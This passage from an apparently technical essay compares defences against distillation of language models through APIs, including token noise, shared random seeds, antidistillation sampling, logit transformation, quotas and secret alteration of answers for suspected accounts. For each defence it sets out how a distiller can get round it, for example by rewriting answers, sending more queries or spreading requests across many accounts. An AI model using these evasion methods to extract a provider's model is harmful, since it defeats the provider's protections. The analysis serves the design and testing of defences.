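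In that one success, the teacher's own maths score also fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This fall is oddly large. The defence acted after the teacher had finished, so removing the reasoning should have left correct final answers intact. Perhaps the software deleted some answers along with the reasoning, or the marking program failed to recognise them. If the training answers had the same fault, the student's score overstates how well hiding the reasoning works.

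Of these defences, replacing randomly chosen answers with wrong ones is the closest to LDP. At a replacement rate of 30%, the teacher lost almost a quarter of its maths score, while the student's score fell by 1.2 points. The coding result is less informative because most of the deliberately wrong programs still passed the tests. LDP differs from this defence in that it would spread errors through every answer instead of replacing some answers completely.

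Jiang assumed a naive attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the responses. A more capable attacker would probably do better, so the defences that failed here would still fail, and the one that succeeded might fail too.

The lack of a score for the student before training is a more serious problem. Jiang divides the defended student's score by the undefended student's, and a result near 1 counts as a failed defence. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a capable model. If it could have scored about 67% in mathematics without any training, the defences had nothing to prevent. A better measure is the share of the improvement that survives:

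retained gain = (noised student − untrained student) / (clean student − untrained student)

Suppose a student scores 60% before training, 68% after training on clean outputs and 64% after training on noised ones. The noise has removed half of the student's gain, but Jiang's ratio is 0.94, which looks like no protection.

### A test a provider could run

A provider could adapt this design to LDP as follows:

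1. Choose a teacher, a set of prompts and students from at least two model families. *Caliber* (2026) notes that, when a provider perturbs the scores its API returns, the effect on a student's accuracy depends on the student's architecture.
2. Store the teacher's clean answers and add noise to copies of them, at budgets from about 10 to 20 per token. If the real service would corrupt each token as the teacher writes, the teacher has to write new answers for every budget. Count the replaced tokens to check that the noise matches the stated ε.
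3. Measure what customers get. Run the programs, execute the tool calls, check the proofs and include some short classification tasks.
4. Train one student on the clean answers and another on the noised ones. Test both on new, noise-free questions, along with the untrained student.
5. Tell the distiller the exact noise distribution, and let it correct for the noise in any way it likes.
6. Repeat the comparison with 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 16 million queries, training a new clean student each time.
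7. Plot the student's retained gain against the customers' score, with a separate curve for each number of queries.

A company that trains its own language models can afford the largest run. Training a student with 7 billion parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10^20 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A single chip performing 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about ten days.

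Published tests most often omit the fifth step. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of defences that alter the output nearly always use each prompt once and train on the unprocessed answers. In one case, deleting repetitive passages before training made the student significantly more accurate than the original evaluation had reported. The paper proposes limiting the number of queries and, separately, the number of distinct prompts, without limiting the work done on the distiller's own computers. The test should also specify what else the API offers, because noise on the text achieves little if customers can still get exact token probabilities.

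In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), students gave more weight to the answers that helped them most on a separate set of problems, without sending new queries. Against the strongest defences tested, they were roughly 50% more accurate than students who weighted all answers equally. Under LDP, the distiller could combine this weighting with noise correction, filtering of improbable tokens and reworded prompts.

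Cleaning the answers can also make the student less accurate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, none of them based on differential privacy. Some hid a statistical mark in the answers so that the provider could later recognise a student trained on them. When the attackers translated the answers into French and back to remove the mark, their students' average accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points. The distiller in a provider's test should therefore try several methods, including no cleaning, and keep the one whose student does best on a separate set of questions.

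Liu and colleagues also found that, with two of the four extraction methods, students' average accuracy fell as the number of training answers rose from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. A provider therefore needs a clean student at each size, or it could mistake such a fall for the effect of its noise. Small differences are also unreliable, so each comparison needs several training runs. For example, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.3% with one of the hidden marks, though there was no reason to expect it to help a student.

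### Protection or delay

Suppose a student trained on n clean answers scores g(n). If noise only reduces the effective sample size to a fraction c of the real one, a student trained on n noised answers scores g(cn). The distiller can then reach any score that clean answers allow by sending 1/c times as many queries, so the noise only delays the distiller. The noise would count as protection if, at a level customers accept, the noised student stayed well behind the clean one as the number of queries grew.

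*With Privacy, Size Matters* contains examples of both patterns, although its students were text classifiers and the noise was in the texts rather than the labels. A classifier trained on a tenth of a collection of 120,000 news articles scored 92.3%. When the articles were rewritten by the method of Utpala and colleagues, a classifier needed the whole collection, ten times as many texts, to reach the same score.

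The gap persisted on tweets. As the dataset grew from about 100,000 tweets to a million, the accuracy of the classifier trained on the originals rose from 91.2% to 97.3%. With rewritten tweets it went from 49.8% to 50.0%, about what a classifier would score by calling every tweet positive. If the rewritten tweets no longer show whether the writer was pleased or angry, they are of little use to a reader, even if they also hinder a distiller. Some of the gap may come from the test rather than the training, because the classifiers were apparently also tested on rewritten tweets, whereas a distiller's student would answer questions that had not been rewritten.

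Both results have a stated budget of 1.14 per token, which implies almost random text. That would explain the result on tweets but not the 92.3% accuracy on news articles, so the noise in the articles was probably much lighter than stated. Counting the replaced tokens before training a student would reveal such a mismatch.

The provider can check whether the gap shrinks as the number of queries grows, testing at least as many as a real campaign has used. If the gap is 8 points at 10,000 queries, 4 at 100,000 and 2 at a million, the noise is only delaying the distiller. If it stays at 8 points from 10,000 queries to 16 million, the provider has evidence of protection against the methods it tried, although no finite test can prove that the gap will last forever.

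Delaying the distiller could still help a provider that replaces its models every few months. If collecting 16 million answers takes ten days, a tenfold slowdown would add about three months. But with 90% of tokens kept, the effective sample size formula predicts a delay of only about two days, and every customer's answer would contain 50 wrong tokens. The formula doesn't account for the harm that wrong tokens do to the surrounding context, so the real delay could be longer.

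## Choosing defences that act on what distillation needs

LDP adds the same noise to everyone's answers, although a customer needs only one good answer and a distiller needs millions. The distiller's answers must also differ from one another, contain enough detail to learn from, and steer the student's training in a useful direction. A defence that denies the distiller one of these things may harm customers less than noise does.

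### Shared random seeds

The software that draws a model's tokens gets its random numbers from a formula that starts with a single number, the seed, so the same prompt with the same seed produces the same text. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, turn the choice of seed into a defence, which they call LADS. For each prompt, the provider does the following:

1. It assigns the prompt to a group of prompts with similar meanings.
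2. It counts how many prompts from that group the account has sent, including this one.
3. It computes a seed from the group and the count, using a secret key.
4. It generates the answer as usual with that seed.

Suppose two customers each ask for a function that reverses a list, in the same words and for the first time. Both requests get the same seed, so both customers receive identical code. If one of them asks again, that customer's count rises to two and the new seed gives a fresh answer. Within any one account, the answers therefore look as they would without the defence. They follow the model's ordinary probabilities, and repeated answers are independent, assuming, as is usual, that nobody can tell the formula's output from true randomness. But a distiller who asks for the function once from each of 24,000 accounts gets 24,000 copies of one answer.

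Diao and colleagues first analyse a simple version for a model that takes no prompt, such as one that generates pictures of faces. Suppose a distiller has K accounts and makes T requests from each. The gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to

1/√(KT) with ordinary sampling

1/√T with shared seeds

The number of accounts disappears from the second formula because every account receives the same sequence of outputs. In the running example, each of 24,000 accounts collects about 667 answers, so the distiller would have about 667 different outputs instead of 16 million, and the limit on the gap would be about 155 times as large.

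When the model takes prompts, the main term becomes 1/√(NT), where N is the number of groups the distiller's prompts fall into. With 1,000 groups, the 16 million answers would count as about 667,000, and this term would be about five times as large as with ordinary sampling. With 24,000 groups or more, this term would offer no protection. Other terms in the formula grow when prompts in the same group differ more. These are all upper limits, so a higher limit does not prove that a student does worse. Diao and colleagues argue that limits of this kind are tight up to a constant factor, but their argument concerns the simple version.

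The LADS experiments used students that learned from Qwen3.5-397B. Each training problem came in ten versions, the original and nine rewordings. With ordinary sampling, the teacher answered all ten independently. Under LADS, prompts in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect grouping. The last column applies the retained-gain formula to the results.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Gain retained |
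|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

This effect is substantial for a defence that leaves each customer's answers unchanged. However, the test favours LADS, because nine-tenths of the prompts were rewordings. The test does not cover a distiller who uses the same number of queries on different problems. If no other account has sent a similar prompt, LADS returns exactly what ordinary sampling would. If two different problems share a seed, the teacher still writes different solutions, and the student can learn from both.

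Diao and colleagues acknowledge that LADS may weaken as prompts become more varied, and that a distiller who worked out the grouping could arrange queries to avoid it. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February may have been more varied than they look. The sample prompt it published, which asks for insights from an expert data analyst, contains no data, so a distiller could have placed it at the start of prompts for thousands of different tasks.

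The grouping also has to work well. In a separate test with 50 accounts and a million generated images, Diao and colleagues varied the strength of the sharing and the accuracy of the grouping. They scored the student's images by distance from real ones, so a lower score means better images. The score was 8.5 without the defence, 9.2 with both settings at 0.7, 21.1 at 0.9 and 29.8 at 1. Most of the protection therefore appeared only when both settings were close to 1.

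Like RAPPOR's memoisation, LADS prevents a distiller from getting fresh randomness by repeating a question from many accounts. But it adds no errors, and a customer who asks again from one account still gets a new answer. It also tolerates mistakes in matching prompts, because two prompts it wrongly groups together share a seed but not an answer.

This defence disadvantages people with separate accounts who ask similar questions. Two students who ask for the same essay in the same words could hand in identical text. Diao and colleagues also mention researchers who deliberately use many accounts to evaluate a model, and recommend giving them access without shared seeds.

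### Answers that mislead a student

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the teacher's probabilities so that it favours tokens that would harm a student. The provider cannot see the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on a set of problems, then stores a second copy with that change. For every possible next token v, the provider compares the two copies:

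harm(v) = ( log p_worse(v) − log p_proxy(v) ) / h

score(v) = log p_teacher(v)/T + w · harm(v)

Here h is the size of the change to the parameters, T is the temperature and w sets the strength of the defence. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token that is more likely under the worse copy has a positive harm value, because training on it would move the proxy towards that copy.

In the "She closed the" example, adding 0.5 to the score of "book" raises its probability from 26.0% to 36.7%, and lowers that of "door" from 70.5% to 60.3% and "window" from 3.5% to 3.0%. The customer still gets a sensible word, and unlike LDP's random replacements, the change pushes the student in a chosen direction.

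In mathematics tests, Savani and colleagues' method could reduce a student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still solved 70% of problems. Raising the temperature, which also makes the output more random, did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. To compare the method with plain noise, a provider can use one of their controls, which shuffles the harm values among the tokens and flips signs at random. The control adds noise of the same size but without the direction.

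Accuracy is a poor measure of what customers lose. One published answer to a question about a painter's sales came from a setting where the teacher solved 70.8% of problems. It began with stray words such as "fiber", then stated that the model could not help with sales calculations, and finally gave the correct total. A test that marks only the final number would count this answer as correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that evaluations should also check whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

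The effect on the student is also less durable than the first results suggested, because the distiller can send more queries. Libon and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 5,231 problems and varying the number of attempts. With twice as many queries as problems, and after deleting repetitive passages, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings they tested. At stronger settings the teacher makes more mistakes, so an honest customer has to retry more often. When Libon and colleagues allowed the distiller as many attempts per problem as such a customer would need, the student again almost fully recovered.

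A distiller can also train the student further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested antidistillation sampling at settings that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the first two settings, the student did worse after distillation than one distilled from an undefended teacher, but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. It also did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so distilling from the defended teacher had still helped. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher performed too poorly to be worth paying for.

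This experiment used a student with half a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But it shows a gap in most of the evidence on defences, including the LADS results, because those students were tested straight after learning from the teacher and not after further training. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences acting on a whole batch of answers could work better than changes to each one. LADS acts on whole batches, although its effect might also shrink after further training.

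#### Changing the style or the wording

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change how the teacher writes instead of directly altering its probabilities. They collect pairs of plain and styled answers to the same problems and average the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Adding this average to the activations as the model writes pushes it towards the style. They use four styles: informal notes, dense jargon, a digression into an unrelated subject, and a wrong attempt that the model then corrects. The provider switches among them at random for accounts it suspects and gives everyone else ordinary answers.

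Styling the answers this way lowered the accuracy of four students by about 6% to 12% on two mathematics tests, while barely affecting the teacher's. Answering 20 problems took 18% longer than with no defence, whereas antidistillation sampling took 3.6 times as long. In the same comparison, 19.5% of the responses from antidistillation sampling lacked a final answer, against 1.0% of the styled responses.

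This defence is weak because style is easy to remove. A simple paraphrasing program failed to restore the answers' value, but student models could learn from them again after a capable language model rewrote them in plain, consistent prose. The digressions and false starts sometimes became better training material than before, perhaps because they left more detail to work with.

Rewriting the teacher's reasoning before release can do more damage. Besides the mathematics losses described earlier, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell to about 10%, close to what guessing would achieve. A version that swapped only 30 tokens per answer had a limited effect, even though a search procedure chose the swaps to harm a student. LDP at 90% accuracy would replace about 50 tokens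 in a 500-token answer, without choosing them to cause harm.

### Probabilities and reasoning

Providers can also release less detail. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, measure the extra detail in an API's logits as

I(X; Z | Y)

where X is the text so far, Z is the list of logits and Y is the correct next token. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is what the logits reveal about the text when the reader already knows the correct token. To reduce it, Fang and colleagues multiply the logits by a learned matrix M, so that customers receive Z′ = MZ.

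For a vocabulary of 100,000, a full matrix would have 10 billion entries. The defence instead adds the product of two thin matrices to the identity matrix, which by itself would leave the logits unchanged. This needs only 6.4 million learned numbers. The matrix is trained to keep the correct token likely and to turn a stand-in student's update away from the one the original logits would cause.

The defence lowered the teacher's accuracy on MATH from 53.8% to 50.4%. A 3-billion-parameter student trained by the standard method scored 44.0% with the altered logits and 50.8% with the original ones. It scored 49.4% when trained on the correct solutions without the teacher's logits. A distiller who noticed the problem could do the same and lose only 1.4 points compared with using the original logits.

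In their supporting theorem, Fang and colleagues prove only that multiplying by a matrix cannot increase the conditional mutual information, which doesn't guarantee a decrease. If M has an inverse, as a matrix of this form normally does, Z can be calculated from Z′ and no information is lost. The defence then works by making the information harder for a student to use, and a distiller who learned M could undo it. It also offers little against a distiller who collects only text, because the defended model still writes fluent answers.

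#### Coarser probabilities

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) protects image classifiers that return a probability for each class. It avoids random noise because an attacker could repeat a query and average the results. The stronger of its two versions releases the same answer for many similar predictions. The provider keeps an ordered list of earlier predictions for each most probable class. For each new prediction, it returns the first entry that is close enough. If there is none, it adds the new prediction to the list and returns it unchanged.

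Suppose the API that sorts emails into four departments has a list for billing that starts with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. A later email gets 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The differences add up to 20 percentage points, which is within the limit of 100 that Tang and colleagues used, so the API returns the first set again. The top department is still billing, and repeating the query reveals nothing new. Tang and colleagues prove that any method of estimating the exact probabilities has an average error of at least a certain size, which grows with the uncertainty that the released answer leaves.

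The attackers in the tests knew how the defence worked and queried the model with either 50,000 natural images or a set of synthetic ones. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any attack produced.

| Image collection | Original model | Copy, no defence | Copy, ModelGuard | Copy, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 | 82.2% | 71.3% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
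| CIFAR100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

An attacker gained about as much from ModelGuard's answers as from the top label alone. Customers still received approximate probabilities, which they might use to decide when a person should check the result. Earlier defences worked less well against informed attackers. With one of them, the Caltech256 copy reached 66.2% when the attacker trained directly on the altered probabilities, but 82.8% when the attacker first estimated the original ones.

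ModelGuard would do little for a chatbot that returns only text, because the chatbot already withholds its probabilities. For a classifier, all accounts would have to share one list of approximations. With separate lists, the same image could produce a different approximation in each account, and combining them would reveal more about the original probabilities.

#### Hidden reasoning

A text-only API can still withhold the reasoning behind an answer, which was the only defence in Jiang's test that clearly hindered a student. Providers of reasoning models commonly release a summary instead, but Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries protect less than they seem to. A weak language model could write out approximate reasoning from a summary and the final answer. After reinforcement learning, students trained on this substitute improved about as much as students trained on the full reasoning.

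The provider could remove more of the reasoning, but some customers pay for it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for its own sake and a distiller may want as training data. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to both.

### Quotas and account monitoring

Limiting access avoids having to make an answer useful to one reader and useless to another. A quota on each account is the simplest limit, but it has to be very low to stop a distiller with many accounts. A distiller with 24,000 accounts, each capped at 100 answers a day, can collect 16 million answers in about a week. A cap of 10 would extend this to 67 days, but it would also block a programmer whose coding assistant makes dozens of requests in an hour.

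A provider therefore has to find out which accounts belong together. Anthropic linked some of the February accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical usage patterns. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the most common routes for fraudulent accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price. They also advise model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since a campaign that looks small to each of them may be large in total.

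Banning accounts one at a time has a limited effect. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the banned ones, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A defence also has to act quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

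Monitoring can still raise a distiller's costs. Anthropic's early evidence from October suggests that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. This is the only figure here from real campaigns, though Anthropic was measuring its own defences. In the running example, a fall of that size would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million answers, which could still be enough to improve a student.

Quotas and LADS also work well together. The simple LADS formula depends on the number of requests per account, which is what a quota limits. A distiller who opens more accounts to get round the quota gains little from repeating the same questions. Neither measure stops someone who has enough accounts and enough different questions.

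### Altering answers only for suspects

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. Unlike uniform noise, this avoids harming every customer in order to reach a few, but it requires the provider to decide whom to suspect.

Suppose a service has 2.4 million honest accounts and 24,000 that belong to a distiller. A detector flags 90% of the distiller's accounts (21,600) and 1% of the honest ones (24,000), so more than half of the accounts that receive altered answers are honest. Targeting is still much better for customers as a whole than uniform noise, which would harm all 2.4 million. But it's worse for a flagged customer if the provider alters answers more heavily because it believes only distillers will receive them.

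Those customers also have no way to find out. The technology news site TNW objected, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, that the government was advising companies to quietly degrade service for people they had proved nothing against. The agencies suggest informing legitimate researchers, but a provider that could reliably identify legitimate users would not have flagged them. Resellers make the problem harder because one account can carry requests from both distillers and ordinary people.

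Ngo and Chattopadhyay defend secrecy on the practical grounds that a banned distiller knows to open another account, while one given altered answers may keep paying for poor data. This depends on the distiller not noticing, yet the agencies themselves describe the accused companies as having sophisticated systems for checking data quality and detecting countermeasures. An individual customer has no such system, so a subtle error is more likely to deceive the customer than the distiller.

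The harm depends on what the provider changes. A digression before a correct answer wastes a customer's time, while a wrong dose or a faulty line of code could injure someone or break a product. A provider with weak evidence of distillation could slow the account down or ask for proof of identity, because an honest customer can see these measures and respond to them. Secretly changing facts would need much stronger evidence, and with that evidence the provider could close the account instead.

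Missed accounts also limit the protection. In the example, 2,400 of the distiller's accounts would escape detection and collect about 1.6 million clean answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay simulated imperfect detection by altering only some of the training answers. Students did markedly worse when at least 75% of the answers were altered, but when 50% or less were altered, they did about as well as students trained on unaltered answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not test what happens to customers who are wrongly flagged.

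A provider that used LDP only on accounts it suspects of distillation would lose the method's main attraction, which is being able to state a privacy budget for everything it releases. The other accounts would receive unaltered answers, which have no finite ε.

### Where LDP is still useful

LDP works well when a provider collects information from its customers. For example, to estimate what share of them asked a health question last week, the provider could have each customer's app flip the tax survey's two coins and send only the noisy reply. With enough customers, the estimate would be accurate, but nobody at the company could be sure whether a particular person had asked one. The app would need to limit repeated reports, because a year of weekly replies at ε = ln 3 adds up to a privacy budget of about 57.

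The provider could use the same method to learn which features people use, which languages they write in or how often an answer was unhelpful. RAPPOR was built to collect such statistics. Debiasing helps the provider here, as it should, because the provider is supposed to learn the total and the customer wants to keep one value private.

### Comparing the defences

The table assumes a distiller who can correct for known noise, clean the answers and continue training. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

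| Defence | Formal guarantee | Cost to users | Effect on a student | As accounts multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDP with 90% of tokens kept | Limits what one answer reveals, but not what a student learns | About 50 wrong tokens per answer | About a fifth less effective data, by formula | Budgets add up and the student gets more data |
| LADS | Each account gets the model's true distribution | None within one account; less variety across accounts | Lost 19–44% of its gain on reworded problems | Similar prompts add little; different prompts still help |
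| Antidistillation sampling | None | Lower accuracy, garbled passages and slower answers | Large losses at first, which mostly disappeared with more queries or further training at milder settings | Extra queries weaken it |
| Stylistic corruption | None | Strange or longer answers for flagged accounts | Accuracy 6–12% lower; rewriting removes the effect | Needs to catch most of the accounts |
| Logit transformation | Cannot add information, but may not remove any | Teacher lost 3.4 points on MATH | Lost about 4–8 points on MATH; ignoring the logits avoids most of this | No change if everyone gets the same matrix |
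| ModelGuard | Limits how exactly anyone can recover the probabilities | Approximate probabilities, same top label | Copies 3–16 points less accurate | No change if accounts share one list |
| Withholding reasoning | None | Answers are harder to check | Large loss in one test; little after reconstruction and further training | No change |
| Quotas and monitoring | A cap per customer, if identities are reliable | Delays, identity checks and wrongful blocks | Less data to learn from | Fails unless the provider links the accounts |
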